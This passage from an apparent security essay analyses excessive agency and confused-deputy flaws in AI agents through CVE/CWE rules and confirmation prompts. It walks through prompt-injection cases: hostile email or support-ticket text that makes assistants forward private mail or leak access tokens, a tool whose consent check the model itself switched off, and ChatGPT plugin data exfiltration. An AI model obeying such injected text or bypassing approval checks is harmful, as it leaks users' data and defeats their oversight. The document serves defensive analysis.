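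The difficulty lies in N, which has the same ambiguity as the "job" in least privilege: it can refer to the product or to the present request. Let N(t) be the permissions that a single task t needs. Let N(product) be the permissions that at least one of the product's intended tasks needs, which is the union of all the sets N(t). There are then two kinds of excess:

- Standing excess is G − N(product), the permissions that no intended task needs.
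- Task excess is the part of G that lies in N(product) but outside N(t), the permissions that other tasks need and this one doesn't.

Standing excess and task excess never overlap, and together they make up G − N(t), everything the agent holds that the current request doesn't need. A developer can remove standing excess once, before release, without breaking anything the product is meant to do. Task excess changes with every request. Removing it permanently would break other tasks, so the agent's permissions would have to change as it works.

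OWASP's examples mostly use the wider standard, N(product), referring to functions and permissions "not needed for the intended operation of the system". Other sources use the narrower one. Identra's *What is excessive agency?*, for example, compares an agent's capabilities with the purpose and authority of the task. Two auditors could therefore both cite OWASP's category and disagree about whether the same agent has excessive agency.

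The result also depends on how finely we divide permissions. If "read the mailbox" is a single permission, a summary of this morning's mail needs it, but if reading this morning's messages and reading last year's are separate permissions, most of the assistant's access is unnecessary. Gmail's scopes don't make that distinction, so a developer who identified this excess still couldn't get a token without it.

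To be useful, N has to consist of operations and resources that someone could list before the model starts work. If we drew it more finely, so that it included only the messages Anna would approve of, every harmful message would exceed the assistant's needs by definition, and calling it excess would add nothing to calling it harmful.

### Three mail assistants

The difference between excessive agency and a confused deputy is easiest to see by comparing three assistants that hold the same token, which lets each read a mailbox and send email from it.

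| Assistant | Product needs | Present request needs | Standing excess | Task excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: only summarizes mail | read | read | send | none |
| B: summarizes and answers mail; the user wants a summary | read, send | read | none | send |
| C: summarizes and answers mail; the user wants the mail answered | read, send | read, send | none | none |

Each assistant finds the stranger's email in the inbox and reads the instruction to forward the user's letters from her lawyer. Suppose the model obeys in all three cases and the letters reach the same address.

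**Assistant A** is OWASP's example. Its developer wanted a summarizer and chose a mail tool that could also send messages. OWASP suggests a tool that can only read, a token with a read-only scope, or a rule that the user must review and send each message herself. With either of the first two, the model can still follow the stranger's instructions and look up the letters, but it can't mail them. At worst they turn up in the summary, which only the user reads, provided the developer also blocks other ways for them to leak, such as a summary window that automatically loads images from addresses the model writes.

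Assistant A is an example of both problems. It was a confused deputy because it used the user's authority on behalf of a stranger who had none, and it had excessive agency because it held a permission it never needed. Removing that permission blocks this attack without making the product less useful. It also prevents the mistaken cancellation, which the idea of a confused deputy doesn't cover. A researcher reporting assistant A has a good case for naming the permission as the flaw, because the product is described as a summarizer but its token also allows it to send.

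**Assistant B**, the one Anna uses, was equally confused and leaked the same letters, but whether it had excess permissions depends on the choice of N. It had none when measured against the product, since answering mail is an advertised function and a developer could match every permission on the consent screen to a feature, but the permission to send was unnecessary for Anna's request, which was only for a summary.

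If a researcher reports B's permissions as the flaw, a narrower token is therefore not enough to fix it. The application would have to withhold the sending tool during summaries and restore it when Anna asks for a reply. It would also have to determine the task from her request before the model reads any mail, because otherwise the stranger's text could lead the model to treat sending something as the task. On this view, B's flaw is that its permissions don't change with its task. Most agents are designed this way, so a developer may not accept it as a defect in one product.

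**Assistant C** has no excess by either measure. Anna asked it to read and answer the morning's mail, so it needs to be able to read and send. Yet it forwards the letters, as A and B did. It resembles the version of Hardy's story in which the compiler needs access to the billing file.

Finer-grained permissions might reveal some excess in C, but removing it would not stop Anna's mail from leaking. Suppose the assistant could read only this morning's messages and reply only to the people who sent them. The lawyer's older letters would then be safe. But the stranger is one of this morning's senders, and his email could instead ask the assistant to paste the rest of the morning's mail into its reply to him. The assistant could do this without any excess permission, because Anna's task requires it to read those messages and answer that sender.

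OWASP could also object to C's autonomy, since C sends messages without showing them to Anna first. Whether that autonomy is excessive again depends on what the task needs. If Anna wants to approve drafts, the assistant doesn't need to send anything unattended. C would then have an excess permission if we counted "send unattended" and "send after approval" as separate permissions. If she wants her mail answered while she is on a plane, the assistant does need to send messages unattended. The table assumes this second case, so a report on C could name the model's obedience or the missing check on who wanted the message sent as the flaw, but not C's permissions.

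### The Supabase demonstration

A 2025 demonstration raises the same questions with a database instead of a mailbox. The security company General Analysis set up a customer support system on Supabase, a database hosting service, and connected the coding assistant Cursor to it through Supabase's tool server. Cursor's credential bypassed row-level security, the rules that determine which rows of a table each user may see.

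General Analysis then posed as a customer and filed a support ticket containing instructions that told the coding assistant to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket. When a developer asked the assistant to show the open tickets, it read this one and followed the instructions. The customer could then open the ticket and read the tokens.

The developer's request needed only permission to read tickets, so the rest of the assistant's access was excessive for that request. It is harder to establish whether any of it exceeded what the assistant's work needs in general. A tool for building databases has to read and change tables, and a developer working on a test copy might reasonably want to give it full access. It is much harder to justify bypassing the row-level rules on a database that holds customers' secrets and accepts text from the public.

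In response, a Supabase engineer wrote that the company had begun wrapping query results in text that discourages the model from following instructions in them, and that its documentation now encouraged users to connect in read-only mode. He called these measures mitigations, said that prompt injection remained unsolved, and added that finer permissions for tokens were in development. Read-only mode would have stopped this attack, because the assistant leaked the secrets by writing them in a message in the ticket. But the assistant could still have read the private table, and a second tool with web access could have been used to leak the secrets.

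The 2026 edition of OWASP's list nearly defines a confused deputy in its entry on prompt injection. In a passage that NTTデータ先端技術 quotes, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or similar channel, and the user's model acts on it "under its own elevated credentials", doing things the attacker could not do directly. The elevated credentials would also fit the list's entry on excessive agency.

### How common excess permissions are

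Surveys show that many organisations have had trouble with agents, but they reveal little about how many agents hold permissions they don't need. Identra cites a 2025 survey for SailPoint, which sells identity management software. In that survey, 80% of companies said their agents had taken unintended actions, 39% said agents had accessed unauthorised systems, and 23% said someone had tricked an agent into revealing credentials. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026) cites a survey of 501 American IT and security professionals by IRONSCALES, an email security company. That survey found in October 2026 that most enterprises deploying agents had already had a security incident involving one.

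The 39% figure is the most relevant to the question. An agent that reaches a system its owners consider off limits has often had working access to it, which means it had more permissions than they intended. But the figure counts organisations, so a company with one misconfigured agent among hundreds counts the same as one where every agent had too much access. Some of the agents may also have got in by exploiting a bug. Both sponsors sell products that such results help to promote.

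Measuring the excess directly would require knowing both G and N for a sample of deployed agents. Companies often can't supply even G. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* observes that very few enterprises have a reliable inventory of which AI components can act and what those components can reach. N is harder to establish because developers seldom write down what each task needs. An auditor can instead use logs to list the permissions that an agent has held for months without using. However, some of those will be necessary for rare tasks, and an agent that uses a permission every day may be using it for things nobody asked for.

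### What an agent loses with its permissions

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high ranking of excessive agency. He argues in ReversingLabs's article that restricting an agent for safety limits its ability to find and close its own security gaps, and that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency" if someone points it at the right thing. He expects companies to respond to OWASP's advice by adding gates and approval steps, which he thinks can't work well because an agent behaves in new ways each time it runs and nobody can approve that behaviour beforehand. He would rather detect failures quickly and have the system adapt.

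Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorisation software, replies in the same article that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled, but ordinary software can strictly limit what a fooled model can do. He recommends credentials that give access only to what the agent needs, expire quickly and can be revoked. He says that limiting an agent to one record instead of the whole database turns "a breach into a log entry". These limits answer Maccherone's point about approval because they don't require anyone to predict the agent's behaviour. Maccherone's alternative also works poorly for actions that can't be undone. Quick detection might stop the assistant from leaking more of Anna's letters, but it wouldn't retrieve the ones already sent.

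How much the objection matters depends on the kind of excess. Removing assistant A's standing excess takes away none of the product's intended functions. Removing assistant B's task excess makes it less convenient, because Anna may have to wait or make a second request when a summary leads to a reply, and the application will sometimes misjudge what she wants. Assistant C has no excess, so any cut takes away part of what she asked for.

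Maccherone's argument is strongest for general-purpose agents, whose makers can't list the intended tasks. If a product is supposed to do anything its user could do at a computer, then N(product) includes almost everything the user can access, so there is almost no standing excess. The agent can still hold far more permissions than any one request needs, but nobody can correct that by choosing permissions at installation.

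Steve Wilson, who co-led the 2026 edition and works for the security company Exabeam, proposes restricting some actions more than others. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026) lists his measures: read-only tools in place of general connectors, requests made under the user's own limited identity, a policy check enforced between the model and other systems, and human approval for anything hard to reverse. Read-only tools would fix assistant A. The policy check could fix B if it took account of the current task. For C, the user's own identity permits everything the stranger wants, so the protection would have to come from the policy check or from Anna's approval of each message.

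## Whether excess permission qualifies as a vulnerability under the CVE and CWE rules

Assistant A, the summarizer that can also send mail, is the strongest example for reporting the permission as the flaw. The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability determines whether such a report could lead to a CVE record, and the cause given in the record would come from the CWE catalogue. The catalogue has an entry for unneeded privileges, and MITRE lists "excessive agency" as an alternative name for it. But under the CVE rules, a weakness is a vulnerability only if somebody can exploit it.

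### What the CVE rules require

Under version 4.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which took effect on August 8, 2024, a vulnerability is one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also mentions conditions or behaviours that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". Most of the rules for applying the definition are recommendations ("should"), and a few are requirements ("must").

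A weakness must be exploitable to count as a vulnerability, so part of OWASP's category does not qualify. If an assistant misreads a client's message and cancels Thursday's meeting, the user suffers a loss but nobody has exploited anything. A researcher who wants a CVE number for assistant A has to demonstrate an attack, such as the stranger's email, even if accidents do more harm in practice.

Rule 4.1.2 also requires a security impact, such as an increase in the attacker's access. An unused permission to send mail has no such impact on its own. It has one if an attacker can get the model to use it, because someone who could previously only write to the user can now have her mail sent to him. The researcher therefore has to show both that the agent has the permission and that the model follows the attacker's instructions.

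The definition's reference to a security policy is harder to apply. On the consent screen, the user explicitly allowed the assistant to send mail in her name, so the attack breaks only the unwritten rule that it should send what she wants sent. The definition accepts an implicit policy, but two CNAs could easily disagree about what that policy contains. If the developer advertises assistant A as a tool that only reads mail, the researcher can cite that explicit statement instead.

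A vendor's claims also matter under rule 4.1.7, which does not normally treat getting past a detector as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect the pattern in question. A report that hostile text got past a prompt injection filter could therefore fail, but one about the token would not depend on the filter.

Rule 4.2.3 forbids a CNA from basing its decision solely on the type of technology, and lists artificial intelligence as an example, so a CNA can't reject the report merely because the product contains a language model. Under rule 4.2.7, a CNA should assign a number whether or not a fix is available, so it shouldn't reject the report because nobody knows how to make language models immune to such emails.

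Under Rule 4.2.7, CNAs should assign CVE IDs to vulnerabilities, not fixes, which also weakens one argument for naming the permission as the flaw. A read-only token would stop assistant A from mailing the letters, but that doesn't make the wider token the vulnerability. Similarly, a network connection isn't a vulnerability just because disconnecting a computer would stop most attacks on it.

A better argument comes from how the rules treat denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker overwhelms a service with traffic. Under rule 4.1.6, such a flood doesn't reveal a vulnerability, but a CNA may count the lack of common defences against it as one. By analogy, a CNA could treat susceptibility to hostile text as a condition common to all agents, and the lack of a standard defence as the vulnerability. This helps a researcher reporting assistant A, because a read-only token is a standard precaution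 for a product that only reads. It helps less with assistant C, which lacks a check on who wanted an email sent, because few products have one.

Under rule 4.1.13, something can also become a vulnerability without any change to the product, because technology and attitudes change. The rule's examples include encryption methods that faster computers have made insecure and unencrypted protocols that people have become less willing to accept. Broad mail tokens may become vulnerabilities in the same way. A token for reading and sending mail is fairly safe in a program that sends only what its user writes, but more dangerous in one that acts on what strangers write. The rule uses "may", however, so a CNA can reject this argument without breaking any rule.

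A supplier's opinion has more weight when the supplier accepts a report than when it denies one. Under rule 4.1.1, other CNAs should agree if a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability. No matching rule covers a supplier that decides the opposite. If the flaw is already public and the CNA with the first claim declines to assign a number, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, an organisation higher in the programme, called a Root, must decide for itself. If the flaw isn't public yet, the researcher must use a dispute procedure.

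Flaws in an agent that a company builds only for its own staff mostly don't qualify for a CVE record, even if the agent can access every file in the company. Under rule 4.2.10, CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available.

### Who set the permission

Under rule 4.1.4, insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities. Under rule 4.1.3, changes an authorised user makes to the defaults should not, if they are well documented or commonly understood. A token's excess permissions can therefore be a vulnerability if they were set by default, but not if the customer chose them.

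| How the assistant got the right to send | Most relevant rule | Case for calling the permission a vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| The developer of a summarizer requests it by default | 4.1.4 | Good, if an attack can use it |
| The developer of an assistant that answers mail requests it, and the user approves | 4.1.4 | Weak, unless the CNA judges each task separately |
| An administrator adds it to a summarizer that came with read-only access | 4.1.3 | Poor, if the change is documented or well understood |

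A record from July 2026 shows a CNA treating an agent product's default as a vulnerability. SingCERT's *Security Bulletin* (2026), a weekly list from Singapore's national response team, includes the record, CVE-2026-59726, among its critical entries. It concerns Ruflo, which coordinates the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. Before version 3.16.3, Ruflo's default deployment exposed the bridge that connects agents to tools, so outsiders could reach the tools. This is a precedent for holding a developer responsible for its defaults, but not for calling a permission excessive, because the fault was outside access rather than an agent having more tools than it needed.

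The user's consent to the permission doesn't bring the case under rule 4.1.3, because that rule concerns changes from the default, and someone who approves the only set of scopes offered has accepted the developer's default. Developers who cite consent may have a stronger argument if the consent screen let the user refuse the sending scope and keep the summaries. Even then, any options the developer preselected would still be defaults.

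The condition that a change be "well-documented or commonly understood" is also open to argument, because the rule doesn't specify whether the documentation has to explain the risk or only the setting. An administrator who lets a summarizer send mail may not know that anyone who writes to the mailbox can try to make it do so. David C met security professionals who misunderstood prompt injection, so we shouldn't assume that office administrators understand it.

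The Supabase demonstration could fall under either rule, depending on who chose the coding assistant's wide access to the database. If Supabase's standard setup supplied it, a researcher could report an insecure default. If the developer had to turn off a safer setting to get it, the problem under rule 4.1.3 would be the developer's decision. The company's advice to connect in read-only mode suggests that users had to choose the safer option themselves, and so that the standard setup supplied the wide access.

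Sometimes the developer couldn't have requested less access, as with Gmail's scopes for reading mail. If that excess is a flaw, it belongs to the mail service, so a report under MITRE's CWE-1220 (Insufficient Granularity of Access Control) would go to Google rather than to the summarizer's developer.

### One vulnerability or two

Suppose a researcher reports two problems to assistant A's developer: the model obeys instructions in a stranger's email, and the token allows it to send mail although no feature uses that right. Under rules 4.1.10 and 4.2.11, the CNA should consider whether the problems can be fixed independently and, if so, give them different CVE IDs. Under rule 4.1.11, it should treat conditions that depend on each other to cause a vulnerability as a single vulnerability.

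The case for two CVE numbers is that different people can make the fixes at different times. The company that trains the model works on how it follows instructions, while the application's developer can request a narrower token without waiting for that work. A separate number also makes the excess permission harder to overlook. If one record covers both problems and the developer closes it after adding a filter, the token can still send mail, and an attacker who finds wording that gets past the filter can use it. Rule 4.2.8 allows a CNA to treat what an incomplete fix leaves behind as a new vulnerability, but doesn't require it to.

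The example in rule 4.1.11 supports assigning a single CVE ID. In it, a program writes past the end of a block of memory, but only after an integer has grown too large for its storage. A programmer could stop the attack by correcting the arithmetic or by checking the length before writing, yet CNAs should count one vulnerability. An attack that can be stopped in two places therefore doesn't necessarily involve two vulnerabilities.

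A stricter test is whether each problem would still be exploitable if someone fixed the other. If assistant A had a read-only token and an obedient model, the stranger couldn't have the letters mailed to him, but he could still plant a claim in the user's summary that her lawyer had postponed a hearing. If the assistant kept the sending token but its model ignored strangers' instructions, his email would have no effect. A thief who stole the token could send mail with it, but stealing it would require another flaw. On this test, the model's obedience is a vulnerability in its own right, and the excess permission makes it worse.

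That conclusion assumes that a false summary is a security problem and not just a bad answer. The privilege mattered more in an older case in MITRE's *CWE-250*, the entry on unnecessary privileges. A file-transfer program had a memory error and, on one operating system, ran with "setuid" privileges, meaning that it had its owner's rights whoever started it. Most such programs don't need extra privileges, and MITRE notes that the same error isn't a vulnerability in those. The privilege therefore turned an ordinary bug into a vulnerability. If a false summary is only a bad answer, the sending permission does the same to assistant A's bug. But there is still only one vulnerability, because neither the bug nor the permission would be exploitable alone.

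MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* calls such a combination a composite if all the weaknesses must be present at once to produce an exploitable vulnerability, and a chain if they must be reachable one after another. Assistant A is closer to a composite, because the token has its full scope from installation. One composite listed under CWE-250 resembles Hardy's compiler. A high-privilege application let a user name a restricted file for it to process, and the resulting error message leaked the file's contents.

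CNAs already assign one CVE ID to several combined flaws in AI products. CVE Find's *CWE-78 Detalhe* describes CVE-2024-6091, a flaw in an AI agent platform, as a chain of three weaknesses. The platform didn't restrict certain file paths, so an attacker could bypass its incomplete list of forbidden inputs and run operating system commands. SearchLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, also combined three flaws that were given one CVE ID.

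If a CNA can't tell whether two issues are independently fixable, rule 4.2.12 recommends a single number. Assistant A would probably get one number, and the record might list the permission as one cause. If the developer shipped the sending right as a default, the researcher has a better argument for a second number. If an administrator added it later, rule 4.1.3 would probably exclude the permission, leaving the model's obedience as the only candidate.

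The number of records also depends on who made the model. Under rule 4.2.13, products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share one CVE number. If a model counts as shared code and its obedience is the flaw, every assistant built on that model would share a number. Assistant A's unneeded token would still be specific to assistant A. The rule is harder to apply to a model, which developers call over the internet and surround with their own instructions, than to a software library, which they copy into their products. Still, the rule gives researchers a practical reason to name the token as the flaw, since assistant A's developer can correct it.

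### What CWE means by unnecessary privileges

MITRE defines CWE-250 as carrying out an operation with more than the minimum privileges it needs, and adds that this introduces new weaknesses or makes the effects of others worse. MITRE lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative term. It explains that OWASP's category includes excessive functionality and excessive permissions and might apply to several weaknesses, but doesn't mention excessive autonomy there.

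The definition applies to individual operations. Assistant A needs permission to send when it forwards the letters, so that operation has no excess permission. The excess occurs earlier, when the assistant reads the inbox with a token that can also send.

MITRE's code examples work the same way. In one, a program restricts itself to part of the file system, then opens a file chosen by the user while still running with administrator rights. It doesn't need those rights to open the file, but an attacker who exploits the program gets all of them. In another, a program raises its privileges to create a folder and lowers them afterwards, but an error can leave them raised. MITRE advises raising privileges as late as possible, dropping them as soon as possible, and creating single-task accounts where possible.

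By this standard, assistant B also has the weakness. It needs permission to send mail when Anna asks for a reply, but not when it summarizes her inbox. CWE-250 therefore covers task excess, and a developer can't answer a report just by showing that every scope serves a product feature.

Assistant C could meet the standard and still be exploited. Suppose its application withheld permission to send while the model read the mail, then restored it for the replies. Each operation would have the minimum privilege, but the model would already have read the stranger's instruction and could forward the letters once it was able to send. In MITRE's file example, an administrator's rights are dangerous because an attacker may take over the program while it has them. In an agent, the attacker's text stays in the prompt and can take effect several steps later.

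Two of MITRE's other examples involve no attack. One phone app requests the user's location to work out the time zone, although Android can supply the time zone without it. Another requests a precise location to identify the user's US state, although an approximate one would do. The first app resembles a summarizer with a sending tool, and the second a tool whose account can read more than the tool needs. MITRE calls both developers' mistakes weaknesses, but neither app has a vulnerability until someone can exploit the extra access.

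The CWE-250 entry can support either answer. MITRE classifies CWE-250 as a primary weakness, one that exists independently of other weaknesses, which favours reporting the excess permission by itself. But in describing the consequences, MITRE also warns that existing weaknesses "can turn into security vulnerabilities" when a program runs with raised privileges, which implies that the permission makes another fault dangerous.

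The entry is also unclear about how to measure excess. Its definition uses the minimum an operation requires, but a note on AI agents describes designers using components with more privileges "than the user intends". The user's intention is a less definite standard, because Anna may never have considered whether her assistant should be able to send mail while writing a summary. MITRE acknowledges in a maintenance note that "least privilege" has several interpretations, and that CWE-250 may overlap with two neighbouring entries.

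### The catalogue's list for AI products

MITRE added a list of weaknesses for AI products in version 4.20 of CWE, published on April 30, 2026. The list contains 17 of the catalogue's 944 weaknesses, including CWE-250 and CWE-862 (Missing Authorization). It omits CWE-441, the entry for confused deputies. MITRE prefers specific entries, and it did include server-side request forgery, a narrower form of confused deputy in which a web server fetches an address supplied by someone else without making sure that the request goes where it should.

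MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* contains four entries, none about permissions. They cover recognition systems that altered inputs can fool, failure to validate a model's output, prompts that mix instructions with outside data, and unsafe settings for running a model. CWE-250 and CWE-862 are in a separate group of weaknesses also common in other software. MITRE therefore classifies an agent's excess permission as an old kind of mistake, even if agents make it more dangerous.

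Each of the three ways to describe the leak of Anna's letters has a possible entry:

- **The model obeyed the email.** CWE-1427 covers prompts built from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directions.
- **The assistant had more permission than it needed.** CWE-250 covers this, although the case depends on which operation the CNA considers.
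- **Nothing checked the tool call.** CWE-862 covers a missing authorisation check. CWE-1426 covers a product that doesn't properly validate a model's output against its security or privacy policy.

CWE-862 is hard to apply to Anna's case because the result depends on who counts as the actor. The entry covers products that fail to check authorisation when "an actor attempts to access a resource or perform an action". The mail service did check Anna's authorisation, and her token was valid, but nobody checked anything about the stranger. The entry fits Quarkslab's medical assistant much better, because the logged-in patient was plainly the actor and the tool never compared his identity with the requested record.

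CWE-1426 avoids this difficulty because it covers models whose behaviour and output the product can't directly control. A tool call is model output, so a product that carries out every call without checking it against a policy fits the description. The researcher still has to say what the policy should have been, in terms specific enough for a developer to implement, such as "send only to addresses the company has approved" rather than "send only what Anna wants".

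CWE-1427 is the obvious choice for prompt injection, and MITRE's *CWE-1427* permits its use for real vulnerabilities. But according to MITRE's advice on using it, reproduced in CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail*, the root cause might be a different weakness if the main concern is that the product built prompts from third-party sources it should not have trusted, as can happen in indirect prompt injection. The stranger's email in Anna's case is a third-party source. A mail assistant can't avoid using such sources, so "should not have trusted" has to mean that the assistant should have limited what the email could influence.

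In a note in *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, MITRE acknowledges that it is "still difficult to distinguish" common AI attacks from the weaknesses behind them, despite many discussions in its AI working group. Much recent research has concentrated on attacks. The note also plays down the distinction between instructions and data that is central to most accounts of prompt injection. MITRE defines most weaknesses by insecure behaviour, whether it results from design, code, configuration or data, and finds that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from weaknesses common in other software. This is a reason to look for an ordinary mistake, such as an unneeded privilege or a missing check, before attributing a vulnerability to "prompt injection".

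CWE 5.0, released on October 28, 2026, added 16 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). None of them appears to give excess permissions a more specific entry than CWE-250. A new child entry would change its parent's relationships, and MITRE's comparison of version 5.0 with the previous one shows no such change for CWE-250 or the two broader entries above it. The AI-specific group's relationships didn't change either. Those of CWE-862 and the general AI group did, so the release may have affected how the catalogue covers agents' authorisation.

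CWE-441 is now called "Unintended Proxy or Intermediary", without the bracketed "Confused Deputy" that used to follow. MITRE also removed bracketed terms such as "Path Traversal" and "Code Injection" from many other names, so the change was not a judgment on the idea of a confused deputy. CWE-356 is now called "Missing User Interaction for Potentially Unsafe Action". This is close to what OWASP means by excessive autonomy, and researchers can use it to report a missing confirmation step without calling it an excess permission.

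### What actual records name

CNAs cite missing authorisation far more often than unnecessary privileges. GCVE's *Missing Authorization*, a page in a public vulnerability database, lists 19,802 vulnerabilities that refer to CWE-862. GCVE's *Execution with Unnecessary Privileges* lists 665 for CWE-250, about one-thirtieth as many. MITRE's guidance doesn't explain the gap, because MITRE prefers specific entries such as CWE-250 and asks for a review before anyone uses the more general CWE-862.

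The gap doesn't show that privilege mistakes are rare, because a missing check is easier to demonstrate. A tester can log in as one user and open another's record, whereas an unneeded privilege may never cause a visible failure. CNAs also divide privilege problems among several CWE entries. SecurityWeek (2025) reported that missing authorisation ranked fourth in MITRE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp"* (2025) lists three weaknesses related to CWE-250 just outside the top 25: incorrect privilege assignment (26th), incorrect default permissions (27th) and improper privilege management (29th). These figures cover all kinds of software, so they show what CNAs are used to recording, not how often agents have either fault.

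Vulnerability records for language-model products often describe the flaw in terms of the injected text. GCVE's *CWE 1427* includes CVE-2024-3303, published in February 2025, which let an attacker use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue in GitLab, a platform for managing code. The only weakness listed is CWE-1427. The short description gives the technique and what was stolen, but not whether the AI feature needed access to that issue or whether a check was missing.

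The record for Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, is more informative. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, an attacker could put prompt template files in a malicious code repository. When a developer opened the repository in a version of Theia before 1.71.0, the files replaced the AI's system instructions. Combined with chat features available in untrusted workspaces, this could leak data through images or run commands on the developer's machine. The record lists CWE-1427 together with CWE-829, which concerns functionality from an untrusted source. This follows MITRE's advice to look for another root cause when the source is the problem.

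Theia's flaw could also be described as one of excess permissions. The AI could load images and define tasks while working on a stranger's repository, where it needed fewer abilities than in a project the developer trusted. This is task excess, so adding CWE-250 to the record would be defensible. But Theia would still need to stop attackers from replacing the system instructions, because they could use this to mislead the developer even if the AI had no tools.

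Amazon's record for Strands Agents Tools, a collection of tools for AI agents, classifies the flaw as a problem with the prompt text, although the description is mostly about a consent check. One tool ran Python code and normally asked a person for consent first. Before version 0.8.5, a crafted prompt could bypass that request by passing a setting called "non_interactive_mode" through a second tool, which ran several calls together. GCVE's copy of the record shows that Amazon, acting as the CNA for its own product, chose that classification, CWE-1427. In August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation but rated the possible technical impact as total.

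The tool's permission to run code was not excessive, because running code was its purpose. The hostile prompt worked because the model could supply the setting that turned off the check on its own actions. Other developers would have known what to look for in their own tools if a record had cited a missing or faulty authorisation check.

These records show that a CNA can assign a CVE ID to an agent flaw without deciding whether the agent had too much permission. They all appear under CWE-1427, so we can't tell from them how often CNAs choose CWE-250 for agents. In Amazon's case, the developer had already placed a human check between the model and the dangerous action, and the attack bypassed it.

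## Confirmation prompts as a fix

A confirmation prompt, such as the consent request Amazon built into its code-running tool, blocks an agent's action until a person approves it. OWASP recommends such prompts to prevent excessive autonomy, the third cause of excessive agency on its list. Unlike a narrower token, a prompt leaves the agent all its abilities, so Anna's assistant could still answer her mail. But the prompt only helps if it appears for the right calls and Anna reads it.

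### Which calls trigger a prompt, and what the user sees

Developers usually decide which calls need confirmation by the type of operation. According to OpenAI's *Production notes on GPT Actions*, a developer who connects ChatGPT to an outside service can mark an operation, such as booking and paying for a hotel room, as "consequential". ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm it every time and offers no "always allow" button. If the developer leaves an operation unmarked, ChatGPT treats it as inconsequential if it only retrieves data and as consequential otherwise. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a similar rule for its coding agent, Claude Code, which originally asked before changing files or running all but a few safe commands.

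Users can often choose which actions require confirmation. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings that range from asking before every read to allowing every supported action. An intermediate option approves low-risk actions automatically. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending an email, deleting a file and making a purchase.

Prompts also vary in what they show the user. According to Microsoft's documentation for Copilot plugins, the user sees the data Copilot is about to send and can allow or decline. The plugin's developer can write the question the user sees; otherwise, Copilot uses the function's general description. The tool authorisation dialog in Amazon's Cloudscape Design System, a set of interface guidelines, shows the tool's name and lets the user allow the tool for the rest of the chat, so later calls to it run automatically.

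The Model Context Protocol is a widely used standard for connecting models to tools. Its *Tools* (2026) advises applications to ask users to confirm sensitive operations and to show them a tool's inputs before calling it, so that they can spot data about to leak. These are recommendations ("should"), so an application can follow the protocol without them. The protocol does require ("must") applications to distrust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless it comes from a trusted server, so they can't rely on an unknown tool's description to decide whether its calls need approval.

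### Where the check runs

A developer can put the check in the model's instructions, with a sentence such as "ask the user before sending mail". The model will usually comply, but the stranger's email enters the same prompt and may contradict it. The rule is meant to restrain the model, yet it then works only if the model follows it over the email.

The application around the model can enforce the rule. When the model requests to send an email, the application holds the request and runs it only after Anna clicks a button the model can't press. The model can't bypass this check as long as every route to the tool passes through it and the model can't change its settings. In Amazon's tool, the model could change the settings.

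The check can also run in the tool or in the service behind it. OWASP suggests that an application for posting on social media include its approval step in the code that posts. Similarly, Anna's mail provider could hold each message until she approved it from her own logged-in account. That would protect her even if the assistant's application had a bug, or if a thief stole its token and used it from another program, where the application's own prompt would not appear.

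### What a confirmation adds

A tool call doesn't record who wanted it. With a confirmation prompt, Anna supplies that information by confirming that she wants this particular action, so the prompt directly addresses the deputy's confusion.

A confirmation prompt works only if the application asks the right person. In Hardy's story, the customer at the keyboard was misusing the compiler, so if it had asked him to confirm that he wanted his output in BILL, he would have said yes. The compiler would have had to ask Tymshare, whose authority it was using. With Meta's support assistant, the person in the chat was the attacker, and only the account's owner could have given a meaningful answer. Anna's case suits a prompt much better, because she owns the mailbox and the stranger can't see her screen.

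A confirmation prompt doesn't reduce the agent's permissions. OpenAI warns that changing ChatGPT's approval settings doesn't revoke access the user has already granted, and that the user has to disconnect the account to stop future access. If the prompt fails, or Anna approves the wrong request, the assistant can do as much damage as it could without one.

For assistant A, which only summarizes mail, removing the permission to send is a much better fix than a confirmation prompt, though a prompt would work. A summarizer has no reason to send mail, so the user has a good chance of noticing a request to do so. She could also stop the mistaken cancellation of Thursday's meeting, which involved no attacker. But a read-only token prevents both without relying on her attention.

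A confirmation prompt is more useful for Assistant B. Anna asked for a summary, so a prompt asking her to approve sending anything would be out of place, and the developer can't simply remove the permission to send.

Anna asked assistant C for replies, so she expects a series of prompts to approve sending them. Suppose there are twelve, and one would forward her lawyer's letters to the stranger. If each prompt shows only the tool's name and an "allow" button, all twelve look identical, and even a careful user can't tell which is harmful. If the prompts show the recipients, she may notice an address she doesn't know. But the stranger might instead have asked C to include the morning's other mail in an ordinary reply to him. The recipient would then look right, and Anna could detect the leak only by reading the message. C's prompts therefore have to show both the address and the full text,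 and checking all twelve means doing much of the work Anna wanted to delegate.

### The ChatGPT plugins of 2023

Confirming an agent's actions became a practical concern soon after OpenAI launched plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services, in March 2023. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher behind Embrace The Red, noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin when the user had only asked it to open the page.

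Rehberger then tried a plugin with access to private data. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how he set up a web page and opened it with one plugin. Instructions on the page led ChatGPT to fetch the user's latest email through a second plugin, made by the automation company Zapier, and send a summary to an address an attacker could control. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called this the first working demonstration he had seen of such an attack stealing private data through ChatGPT's plugins. Rehberger described ChatGPT as a confused deputy and named the attack Cross Plugin Request Forgery, after a similar attack on web browsers.

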